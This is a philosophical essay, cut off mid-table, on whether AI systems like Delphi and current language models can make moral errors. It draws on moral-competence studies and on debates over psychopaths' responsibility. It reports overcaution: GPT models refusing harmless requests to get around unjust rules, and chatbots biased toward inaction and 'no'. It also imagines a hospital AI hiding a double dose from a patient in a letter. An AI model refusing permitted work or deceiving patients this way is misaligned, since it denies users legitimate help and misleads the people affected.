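Nobody seems to have believed Delphi's verdict that genocide is okay if it creates jobs. The workers almost certainly didn't, and the makers published it as an example of failure. If the verdict was anyone's moral error, it was Delphi's. Whether Delphi could make a moral error depends on what a moral judgement is, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. For them the verdict is false, whatever produced it. But a sentence can be false without expressing anyone's judgement. If a printer accidentally drops the word "not" from "Torture is not permissible" in an ethics textbook, the result is a false moral claim that neither the author nor the printer believes. Realists therefore need a separate account of when a sentence expresses a belief.

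Even so, moral realism is the best hope for the view that a system without values could make a moral error. If wrongness is a fact like any other, a system might have a false belief about genocide just as it might about geography, though Haugeland would rule out both. We would expect such a belief to show up consistently across different descriptions of the same act, but Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel and torturing one "if others don't see it" okay. Anybody with a belief about torturing cats in secret would have judged both the same way.

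Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, so judging genocide wrong means being against it. Delphi's comments included "It's disgusting", but there is little reason to think that it felt disgust. The philosopher Patricia Churchland, who tried the program, told Metz that morality builds on attachments, above all between parents and children, and that neural networks feel nothing. Expressivists would say that if Delphi had no attitudes, its "okay" was no more a moral judgement than the lines of an actor playing a war criminal.

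Expressivists can call the verdict wrong even if there is no attitude behind it to criticise. They can say that the sentence still has its ordinary meaning, and that in calling it wrong we voice our own opposition to genocide. This is a good reply, and it lets them reject the verdict without saying that Delphi made a moral error. But they should be more careful about ruling out attitudes in machines altogether, because many of them think of a moral attitude as a settled disposition to plan and act in certain ways, which may not require any feeling. Jiang and colleagues did use Delphi's verdicts to choose sentences for a story-writing program. Yet the verdicts guided the stories only because the researchers had connected the two programs, and nothing suggests that Delphi was for or against anything the characters did.

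According to Sharon Street's constructivism, the standard for a person's judgement comes from that person's other values. Suppose the nurse's colleague, who thought the patient needn't hear about the double dose, would be furious if his own doctor hid a mistake from him. If he can't point to any difference between the cases, his judgement is wrong by his own standards. A system that values nothing has no such standards, so on this view it can't make a moral error, however bad its output.

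One could object that Delphi did have a standard it could violate, since it also gave the verdict that genocide is wrong, which conflicts with its approval of genocide that creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues built a later version, DelphiHYBRID, that checks for such conflicts. It breaks a question into parts and paraphrases, gets Delphi's verdict on each, and adds the results of ten moral rules taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then searches for the overall verdict that satisfies the most logical constraints. Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral, while DelphiHYBRID's was negative. The new version did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

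Street has a strong reply. A conflict shows that one of the two verdicts has to go, but not which one. A program could become perfectly consistent by approving of all genocide. A person gives up the verdict about jobs because she cares far more about the people who would die. In DelphiHYBRID, the makers influenced which verdict was dropped by adding Gert's rules. But on Street's account, someone who valued genocide above everything else, with complete consistency, would not be making a mistake either. Street is willing to accept results like this. Most people would say that such a person was more badly mistaken than anybody, so they can't comfortably use Street's account to clear a machine of moral error.

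Functionalists hold that anything that plays the role of a moral judgement is one. Roughly, it must respond to the features of an act, combine with other beliefs, influence what one does and give way to good objections. Delphi sometimes responded well to the features of an act. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of detail, and report that added details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. But Delphi could also respond to details that shouldn't matter. It condemned killing a bear or a cute bear, but not an ugly bear.

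Delphi didn't fill the rest of the role, because its verdict didn't lead it to do anything and a user who disagreed couldn't argue with it. So a functionalist should probably say that Delphi didn't judge, but that a more capable program might.

Critics of functionalism will say a program could play the whole role and still care about nothing. The functionalist can answer that caring is part of the role. Suppose a program made an effort to learn what a patient would want to know, gave up other goals to protect the patient's rights, and held firm when a user pressed it to keep quiet. It would be odd to insist that this program valued nothing. This answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks caring requires feeling, but if it is right, a system that values nothing can't play the whole role.

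### Short of full moral agency

A 2022 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* held Delphi and similar programs to a higher standard, using three levels of machine morality from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. At the lowest level, the moral significance of a machine lies entirely with its designers and users. At the middle level, the machine can assess moral challenges and respond to them. At the highest level, full moral agency, it makes moral decisions autonomously. The article concluded that Delphi had not reached the highest level and that more data alone would not get it there.

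One reason was that moral questions have no answer key. A moral program has only people's judgements to work from, and its makers must use their own moral views to decide which to keep. Another reason was that such programs recombine old judgements and have no principled way to tell a good new moral idea from a bad one.

The article also described a test of Delphi with 152 prompts, based on a questionnaire by the psychologist Albert Bandura about how people talk themselves out of their moral standards. Delphi mostly rejected prompts that used euphemisms or blamed the victim, but it accepted almost every prompt that excused a wrong by appealing to a higher purpose or shifting responsibility to someone else.

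That result shows that Delphi was easily led, but so are people, which is why there was a questionnaire of Bandura's to adapt. People, like Delphi, also have no answer key. The point about new moral ideas is stronger. Somebody who grew up in the slaveholding town could come to reject slavery because it clashed with other things she valued, even if all her neighbours approved of it, but Delphi had no comparable way to change. In Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, Delphi answered "It's wrong" to the question about genocide that makes everybody happy, but its makers had reportedly updated the software three times by then.

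## Language models tested for moral competence

Delphi's makers scored it by how often people agreed with its answers. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argued that such scores measure only moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. Moral competence is the ability to produce such outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know of their language and how they use that knowledge on a given occasion.

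A model can perform well on moral tests by imitation. Its training text contains most published moral test questions and what people have said about them. Suppose a chatbot advises the nurse to tell the patient about the double dose. It may have responded to the patient's right to know, or it may have reproduced what people usually write in reply to such questions. It is difficult to tell which happened, and Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem.

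Joshua May, who teaches philosophy at UAB, and his co-authors propose several tests of moral competence, according to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Adversarial tests use questions that are new to the model and that it will get wrong if it guesses the expected answer. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother, which a model might mistake for incest because the two look similar. Other tests change one detail of a scenario at a time. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but fine if you are planning her surprise party, so the verdict should change when the party is added, but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday. Both kinds of change are necessary, because a model that gave the same verdict on everything would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though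 he thinks future ones might be.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies, published in 2025 by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, that compared the moral decisions of language models and people. The first study gave 22 problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models showed a stronger bias toward inaction, known as omission bias, than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

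In the second study, which had 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the nurse asks "Should I tell the patient?" and when she asks "Should I keep this from the patient?", so its advice would depend on her wording. People's answers changed slightly with the wording but showed no bias towards "no". An early version of the work, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports that both biases appeared again in a third study, which compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

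The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. A version that had only learned to predict text and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither bias. The version its makers had tuned to be a good chatbot showed both. Maier told Dolan that the attempt to make the model behave well had caused the biases. Nobody wanted a chatbot that answers "no" to both a question and its opposite, so this looks like a design fault similar to the Pentium's.

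Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, made even smaller changes. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked the model to pick one. They created 16 versions by renaming the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", swapping the order, changing the punctuation between sections and turning the last instruction into a question.

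| Model | Verdicts that changed with the new labels | Same verdict under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 1.28% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 19.8% | 12.61% |

They also measured the preferences of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of a model called OLMo, but ran the full set of rewordings only on these four. They found a flaw in the earlier study whose scenarios they had borrowed. In about three quarters of the scenarios that pitted old against young, "Case 1" spared the old, so a model that simply tended to answer "Case 1" seemed to value the old above the young.

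Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That is too strong for the largest model, which gave the same verdict under all 16 prompts in one in eight scenarios. Coin tosses would do that in about one in 33,000. The model's consistency also depended on what the choice was about. Its verdicts flipped 16% of the time on average when the two outcomes differed only in whether people or pets survived, and 70% of the time when they differed only in whether men or women survived. The 16% rate is harder to excuse than the 70% rate, because there is no good reason to spare one sex over the other, and a model that has to choose anyway will do so on some irrelevant basis.

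### A stable view behind unstable answers

All of these models are now old. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model might answer "yes" because of the verdict it gives, or because the model is biased toward that word or toward the position where it is printed. To separate these causes, Huang asked both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", printed the options in both orders, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters.

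Every model still had some bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias, 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Of this, 0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards whichever option came last. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, seemed almost free of bias in ordinary yes-or-no questions. With neutral letters, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so it leaned towards approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed.

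Huang also had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 different formats. The difference between the ratings gives the model's stance, θ, which runs from −1 to +1. The stances varied little from one format to another. Huang then described the chance *p* that a model endorses a course of action by the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where *m* is the strength of the pull from the wording, which helps the course of action under one phrasing and hurts it under the opposite one, and *s* measures how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. Take *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. A model with a firm stance of 0.8 will endorse the action 99.6% of the time under the favourable phrasing and 92% under the unfavourable one. If its stance is only 0.1, the same pull moves it from 88% to 27%. The data had this shape: wording mattered most where a model was nearly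 undecided.

When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, they gave a definite decision 97.5% of the time, and these decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). So a model that contradicts itself on yes-or-no questions may still have a consistent view, and the contradictions may come from the question format. Huang adds that a consistent view is not enough for moral competence.

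### Can models reason well about a case?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has worked on several of these tests, is more optimistic than May. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay on his group's results, he writes that the best systems probably reason about morality better than the median human. His earliest evidence comes from Kilov and colleagues, who gave models and people twelve short written cases. Participants had to pick out the facts that mattered, connect them with reasons, build an argument and reach a conclusion. Judges who didn't know which answers came from machines rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. The models did worse when the researchers buried the cases in irrelevant detail.

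Twelve cases are very few, so Lazar's group later built a set of 1,000. This time irrelevant detail hardly affected which facts the models picked out. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a different group's finding that seems to conflict with this, that incidental emotional details could shift models' verdicts by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both can be true, because a model may list the right facts and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on them. Few tests would detect this, since even tests that score a model's justification usually don't check whether it supports the decision, according to a survey of the field in *Position* (2026).

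Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning on a much larger scale in *MoReBench*. They had philosophers write a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, giving more weight to the more important points. In the nurse's case, one criterion might be whether the answer mentions that the patient could need the information for later treatment. An automated judge checked each model's analysis against the scheme. The best models scored about 60 to 70%.

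Zhu and Lazar doubt that this is a poor result, because no human wrote an analysis under the same conditions. The philosophers had been asked to list everything that matters, while the models had been asked to write an essay. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task and counted how much of each philosopher's scheme appeared in the model's. On a sample of 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 89.0%, compared with between 68% and 72% for the same models' essays.

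They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, and the models' average essay score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because general criteria are easier to meet and scores would probably have risen even if the original criteria had been sound.

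The small models' results are another reason for caution. Mistral 7B, a very small model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet when Oh and Demberg tested a version of Mistral 7B, it gave the same verdict under all 16 prompts in only five of 50,000 scenarios. If a model can list nearly everything that matters in a dilemma and still choose an option by its label, its knowledge of the considerations isn't producing its verdicts. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons, but the results do show that ignorance of moral considerations is seldom the problem.

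### Seven rungs and a library

Preferences can also be unreliable across cases even if each looks sensible alone. An earlier study had claimed that large models have coherent preferences over all sorts of outcomes, and more so as they grow. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by taking statements from that study and turning each into a "ladder" of seven, in which one valuable feature gets steadily stronger. An invented ladder about the nurse's hospital might run:

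1. The hospital tells no patients about dosing errors.
2. It tells patients whom an error has disabled for life.
3. It tells all patients whom an error has seriously harmed.
4. It tells all patients whom an error has harmed at all.
5. It also tells patients whom an error could have harmed.
6. It tells all patients about every dosing error in their treatment.
7. It does this and lets them read the records of its investigation.

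The fourth rung stands for the original statement. The model chooses 20 times between each rung and the same unrelated outcome, such as a town getting a new library, with the order reversed in half of the trials. Suppose it chooses the hospital 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times as we go up the ladder. The model passes because it never chooses a more open hospital less often than a less open one. It would have failed if it had chosen the fifth rung only 9 times, one fewer than the fourth, because the hospital on the fifth rung tells more patients the truth.

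With 100 ladders and 30 rival outcomes, each model produced 3,000 such results. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of them without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with size. Lazar reports that the best models scored between 70% and 80%, and that models asked to directly compare two rungs of the same ladder picked the higher one about 97% of the time. The models could tell which hospital was better, but their choices did not reliably reflect the difference.

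The pass mark is so strict that one lost choice in twenty is enough to fail a ladder, though one lost choice proves little by itself. A model can also pass for a bad reason. If it always answered "A", it would win exactly 10 times on every rung, so its number of wins would never go down. Ajayi and colleagues also report measures of the overall trend, which helps with both problems. Lazar also concedes that people are seldom coherent, but replies that courts, neighbours and our own psychology hold us to our commitments, and that models have less of this support.

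Lazar suspects that models are most coherent on topics close to their safety training and fall back into a jumble of different characters on others. His group has not yet tested this. If he is right, whether a model's wrong verdict reflects anything stable may depend on the topic.

### Telling a moral error from a malfunction

Two hypothetical chatbots both tell the nurse to keep quiet. The first changes its advice when she puts the options in a different order. The second keeps its advice, and when she asks why, it says the patient wasn't harmed. If the patient had fallen ill, it would have advised her to disclose the mistake. It also says that a clerk who opens a stranger's letter by mistake and reseals it needn't tell anyone. Its answers all follow from one premise, that people have a right to know about a mistake only if it has harmed them.

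If that premise is false, the steady chatbot has gone wrong in much the same way as the nurse's colleague. The wavering chatbot is more like a faulty chip. This suggests a test in three steps:

1. Change things that cannot matter, such as labels. If the verdict changes, and the question was not close to a tie, the verdict did not rest on a moral consideration.
2. Find a premise that would explain the verdict, and try new cases that the premise would decide. A judge who holds the premise should follow it there too.
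3. Argue against the premise. If the verdict depended on it, a judge who gives up the premise should reconsider the verdict.

The first step is not enough by itself, because the Pentium also gave the same wrong quotient every time but had no mistaken belief about division that would show up anywhere else. Because of Huang's results, we should also take this step in several formats, including free text, before deciding that a model has no view.

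The bias towards "no" fails at the first step, so a verdict that depends on it looks like a malfunction. Omission bias is harder to classify. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that follows this principle may be making a moral error or no error. But the models in Cheung's first study favoured inaction even when acting would break no moral rule. Explaining that would require a principle like "when in doubt, do nothing", which is a sensible policy for a cautious company but a poor general guide to action.

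Lazar describes another promising candidate for a moral error. He and two colleagues wrote harmless requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority. OpenAI's GPT models refused these at nearly the same high rate as requests they had good reason to refuse. A premise that all rules deserve obedience would explain the refusals, and that premise is plainly false. But if asked, the same models would almost certainly say that Rosa Parks was right to keep her seat on the bus. If so, they don't hold the premise, and the refusals are more likely to be a habit learned in training than a moral error. Lazar blames the published rules that OpenAI trains its models on. If OpenAI wanted this behaviour, it isn't a malfunction either, and the mistake is the company's.

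A moral error can also be a malfunction. If the steady chatbot's makers meant it to be completely honest with patients, it has malfunctioned, even though its advice follows from a premise. So we can use the test to find out whether there is a judgement behind a wrong verdict, but not what the makers wanted.

### People who waver

Human verdicts are also sensitive to framing. *A moral Turing test* notes that people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they must push him onto the tracks themselves, and it reports a similar pattern in two GPT-3.5 models. But many philosophers think that pushing someone is worse than diverting a trolley towards him. If they are right, people who treat the cases differently are responding to a reason. The first step of the test therefore requires a moral judgement about which changes are irrelevant. This judgement is easy for "(A)" and "Case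 1" but will be harder for more interesting changes, where people who disagree about morality may also disagree about which models have malfunctioned.

Suppose the nurse's colleague would have answered differently if she had asked "Are you saying I should hide it?" instead of "Should I say anything?" By the test, he had no settled view that patients needn't know. We may well still blame him for answering so carelessly when a patient's rights were at stake, especially if he thinks hard before choosing a restaurant. His wavering can express indifference, and not merely be a malfunction, because he takes other things seriously.

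The same wavering doesn't show carelessness in a system that values nothing. It cares about nothing, so it can't have given the patient's rights too little thought compared with something else it cared about. An unstable verdict is therefore evidence against moral error in both the human and the system, but only the human might still be accused of carelessness.

### Knowing what matters and caring about it

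Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Nearly all of his group's tests concern the ability. He thinks that current models have this ability comprehensively for single cases, and that nothing fundamental prevents them from acquiring the disposition. May denies that current models are competent at all, but the two disagree less than it seems, because May requires evidence that a model's outputs depend on the relevant reasons, which a good list of considerations doesn't provide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a still stronger sense of competence, which includes motivation and concern for others, and says that current models lack it.

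The steady chatbot could pass all three steps without any such concern. A barrister can argue from a false premise she doesn't believe, apply it consistently to new examples and withdraw the argument when the judge refutes the premise. Her disbelief becomes apparent when she argues the other side the following week. Haas and colleagues make the related point that models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. So we should also check whether the model keeps the premise when the user, topic and assigned role change. If it does, we have some reason to attribute the premise to the model rather than to a role it was playing.

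Even that wouldn't show that the model cares about patients. None of these tests measures the emotions that Scheffler counts as part of valuing. At best, they could show that a model has a stable belief about what people owe one another and that its advice depends on that belief.

Such a belief might be enough for a mistake. A scholar of Jewish dietary law who is not religious and eats whatever she likes can still wrongly conclude that a dish is kosher, and a rabbi can correct her. But she hasn't betrayed any commitment, and it would be absurd to accuse her of impiety. A chatbot that values nothing could perhaps be wrong about patients' rights in the same way, without showing patients any disregard. Unlike the chatbot, though, the scholar cares about getting the law right, and Haugeland thought anyone must care about getting things right in order to be mistaken.

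## The psychopath who knows the rules and does not care

A scholar can master dietary law without feeling bound by it. Psychopaths seem to treat morality this way. Many can say which acts are wrong, but this makes little difference to what they do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such people deserve blame, and their disagreement bears on any machine that gives good moral verdicts but values nothing.

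### The ability to see what is wrong

Strawson thought we exempt people who can't take part in ordinary relationships, but he said little about which abilities they lack. In a 1994 book, R. Jay Wallace argued that a person is accountable only if she can grasp and apply moral reasons and govern her behaviour by them. He thought it unfair to hold someone to a demand, and so expose her to resentment if she fails to meet it, when she could never have seen the point of the demand. Wallace meant general powers, which people keep even when they aren't using them. The nurse's colleague can't escape blame by saying that the patient's rights never crossed his mind, because he was able to think of them.

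Susan Wolf's best-known example, from a 1987 essay, is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison or to their deaths on a whim. He does what he wants and, on reflection, approves of what he wants. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because responsibility requires both that an act come from the person's own values and that the person be able to tell whether those values are any good. JoJo acts on his own values, but his upbringing left him unable to recognise right and wrong.

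In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made responsibility depend on responsiveness to reasons. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains the two components of this responsiveness. Receptivity is the ability to recognise that something counts for or against an act, and reactivity is the ability to regulate one's behaviour accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity, which requires a person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. Somebody who would cancel a trip if the ticket cost £1,000, but not if it cost £2,000, hasn't understood expense as a reason. Reactivity requires only that the person would act on a good reason in some possible situation, so a thief who ignores cameras but would stop for an armed guard is reactive. Fischer and Ravizza also require people to see themselves as fair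 targets of resentment and gratitude.

Psychopaths are a hard case for all these philosophers because they can reason about their own advantage, but it is doubtful whether they can see other people's interests as reasons to act.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy comes in degrees, and clinicians usually measure it with a 20-item checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which includes superficial charm, habitual lying and lack of remorse. Sinnott-Armstrong estimates that psychopaths make up less than one percent of the population but a much larger share of prisoners. One of them, Jack Henry Abbott, wrote in a book of prison letters that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) quotes Abbott and compares this to how AI systems can imitate emotions without having them.

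Much of the evidence about psychopaths' moral understanding comes from a children's test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. The experimenter describes a misdeed, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at a different school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, by their fourth birthday most children say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the rules changed.

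In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to twenty inmates charged with murder or manslaughter, ten of whom were psychopaths. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated both kinds of misdeed alike. When Blair asked why it is wrong to hit a child, some of them said it is not socially acceptable. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't understand what makes moral rules moral.

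Blair's psychopaths tended to say that breaking any rule would be wrong, no matter who permitted it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that this is odd, because someone who thinks every rule is a convention should say that hitting is fine if the teacher permits it. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release, but people who regard every rule as a moral one could give the same answers.

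Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 prisoners that half of the misdeeds on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out which. This meant the prisoners could not try to look reformed by calling everything wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, whereas intelligence explained 54% of the variation. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

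This test was better than Blair's in some respects, since it had over five times as many participants and gave them no reason to exaggerate. But Levy objects that it asked prisoners what normal people would think, whereas Blair had asked them what they themselves thought. A clever person can answer the new question without sharing those views, like the abolitionist who bets on his neighbours' answers. Knowing how many misdeeds belonged in each group also helped the prisoners. And scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did predict worse performance. Levy suggests that prisoners had to rely on their own reactions when they couldn't work out the answer, and that those with blunted emotions then did badly.

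Sinnott-Armstrong's later work brings him closer to Levy. He and his collaborators found that words such as "murder" triggered an automatic negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. The response was weak or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, who still responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. It takes less than a second, so it is hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. This is compatible with the 2012 result, because a person can know that something is wrong without appreciating it. But an automatic response may not be a good measure of appreciation. A judge who has tried murder cases for thirty years may no longer flinch at the word, yet she may appreciate the wrongness of murder better than most people.

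It is also unclear how much Turiel's test reveals about anyone. Boxers may punch each other because they have agreed to it, but that doesn't make the rule against punching people a convention. Shoemaker cites a study that matched conventional and moral misdeeds for seriousness and found that normal children no longer distinguished between them. If that finding is right, a psychopath who fails to distinguish them may not lack anything that other people have.

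Other tests have found little wrong with psychopaths' moral judgement. In 2013, Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg reviewed studies using Turiel's test and five other tools, and concluded that any deficits seemed subtle, much more so than psychopaths' behaviour would suggest. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a 2013 study of 102 students, found that those with stronger psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do in moral dilemmas, but not in what they judged acceptable. So real psychopaths probably know fairly well what other people condemn, but the experiments don't show whether they themselves believe it is wrong.

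### Cruel, blameworthy, both or neither

Philosophers often simplify the case by stipulating a psychopath who reasons well in general but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. On Wallace's view, we can't fairly hold such a person accountable.

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, treats Watson's 2011 view as the middle position. Watson called psychopaths "not just dangerous but cruel" because they reflect on what they do and can endorse the pain they cause. But he thought that holding someone accountable means addressing moral demands to them, which makes sense only if they are capable of mutual recognition. On his view, the cruelty is therefore attributable to psychopaths, but they aren't accountable for it. Shoemaker also distinguishes kinds of responsibility, which allows for the same result. He argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive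 to moral reasons, which counts against holding them accountable, but their acts can still reveal what they are like.

Levy has changed his position. In 2007 he relied on Blair's experiment to argue that a psychopath who thinks stealing is no worse than double-parking is much less responsible for stealing than an ordinary thief, and perhaps not responsible at all. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols replied that we also blame people for breaking mere conventions. In 2013 Levy argued that the blame an act deserves depends on its moral content, meaning what the agent intended and which facts he took to be relevant. This argument doesn't depend on what psychopaths know about the rules.

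Suppose a psychopath in the slaveholding town of 1850 skips the hunt for an escaped slave because he can't be bothered, breaking a rule that everyone around him considers moral. The next evening he robs a neighbour. Levy would say that, from the psychopath's point of view, both acts are the same, since each ignores a rule that matters only to other people. Skipping the hunt has little moral content, because the slave's right to freedom played no part in his decision. Levy concludes that the robbery also has little moral content and so deserves little blame.

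But the two evenings differ slightly even from the psychopath's point of view, because when he robbed his neighbour he knew that she would suffer, and he went ahead. Levy accepts that a psychopath can know this, but says that the psychopath doesn't disregard her suffering *as a moral reason*. The dispute is largely about whether that matters.

Levy also argues that many psychopaths barely understand what it is to have a life with plans. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he wasn't qualified for any of them. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. If psychopaths can't conceive of a life as having a past and a future, they can't intend to ruin one. Levy admits that this may not excuse the more successful psychopaths, who can follow a plan for years.

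T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert hold that the psychopath is blameworthy. Scanlon observes that someone who can't see why your injury should count against his action still holds that it doesn't count. Talbert imagines two people who knowingly injure you to get what they want. Neither considers whether you have a claim against being injured, though one could have and the other, a psychopath, could not. Both are aware of the same consequences and act for the same reasons, so Talbert sees no justification for resenting only one of them.

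Dana Nelkin answers that lacking respect for someone is not the same as disrespecting him. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical judgements are about getting tasty food. If Psychlops eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter, but it is merely ferocious. Nelkin thinks that the psychopath can't show any more ill will than Psychlops, since he can't see anyone's interests as reasons either. She therefore denies that he is even cruel. Talbert replies that a psychopath, unlike Psychlops, constantly weighs reasons in a human society, and can set himself against your interests just because they are yours. He also objects that if cruelty requires the thought that someone's moral standing is not a good enough reason to spare him, as Nelkin's argument implies, then ordinary wrongdoers who never have this thought aren't cruel either.

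Talbert is most convincing about psychopaths who enjoy hurting people because they know the victim hates the pain. He is less convincing about psychopaths who don't see pain as a reason not to cause it, since they are closer to Psychlops. Wallace's worry about fairness also remains, because no one chooses to be a psychopath. Nerantzi traces much of the disagreement to different ideas about blame. If blame is a burden we impose on people, we should ask whether they had a fair chance to avoid it. If it is a demand that they justify what they did, a general ability to reason may be enough to make them blameworthy. Experiments on psychopaths can't show which idea of blame is right.

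### The machine with the right answers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write to patients. The system values nothing, but it judges moral cases well, as some language models seem to do on tests. If anyone asks whether patients have a right to hear about dosing errors, it answers yes and explains why. Yet it writes a patient a letter that conceals a double dose.

The system may have Wallace's first power, if grasping a moral reason only means being able to state it and draw the right conclusion. It lacks the second, because governing yourself by a reason requires treating it as a reason, and nothing counts as a reason for this system. Engineers could make it check each letter and block any it judged wrong. That would prevent some bad letters, but the system still wouldn't be blocking them for the patients' sake.

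One could object that Wallace asks about powers, and a system that values nothing now might still be able to value things. People with severe depression, for example, may care about nothing for weeks without losing the capacity to care. But these people cared about things before, and they can recover without anyone rebuilding them. If the system could come to value things only through further training, it has the power to value only in the sense that a newborn baby has the power to speak French, which is that it could acquire the ability later.

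Wolf's condition requires an agent to have values and to be able to tell whether they are good or bad. JoJo meets only the first part, because he can't tell that his values are bad. The system fails the first part because it has no values, though it can tell good values from bad ones.

It is easier to argue that a machine is responsible under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because responsibility then depends partly on a pattern of responses, which we can measure, as in May's tests of moral competence. If the letters changed appropriately with the moral reasons, the system would appear both receptive and reactive to those reasons. A functionalist would then doubt that it valued nothing, but others could say that it follows the pattern without recognising anything as a reason. The system would also have to see itself as a fair target of resentment, and writing "I deserve your anger" doesn't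 show that it does.

For Watson and Shoemaker, the letter can't be callous if the system has no cares to express. Levy would find even less moral content in the letter than in the psychopath's robbery, because a psychopath at least treats some facts as relevant to what he does.

Scanlon and Talbert are the most likely to blame the system, since they don't require moral competence. But they do require a judgement about reasons. In one example from the debate, a psychopath robs a shop because he wants a beer. He judges that his wish for a beer counts as a reason and that the cashier's fear doesn't. The hospital's system makes no such judgement about the patient. If we ask whether the patient's interests count, it even outputs "yes".

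If what the system says expresses its judgement, the letter goes against that judgement. We might then compare the system to a weak-willed nurse who knows she should tell the patient and doesn't, except that nothing tempted the system. The nurse gives in to something, such as fear of a scene or a wish to get home, and we blame her for letting it outweigh the patient's rights. Philosophers who think ill will lies in what an agent wants, rather than in what it judges, might treat a machine with a goal differently.

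| View | The psychopath | A system that judges well and values nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Not accountable, because he can't grasp moral reasons | Not accountable, because it can't govern itself by reasons |
| Wolf | Not responsible, if he can't recognise right and wrong | Not responsible, because it has no values to act from |
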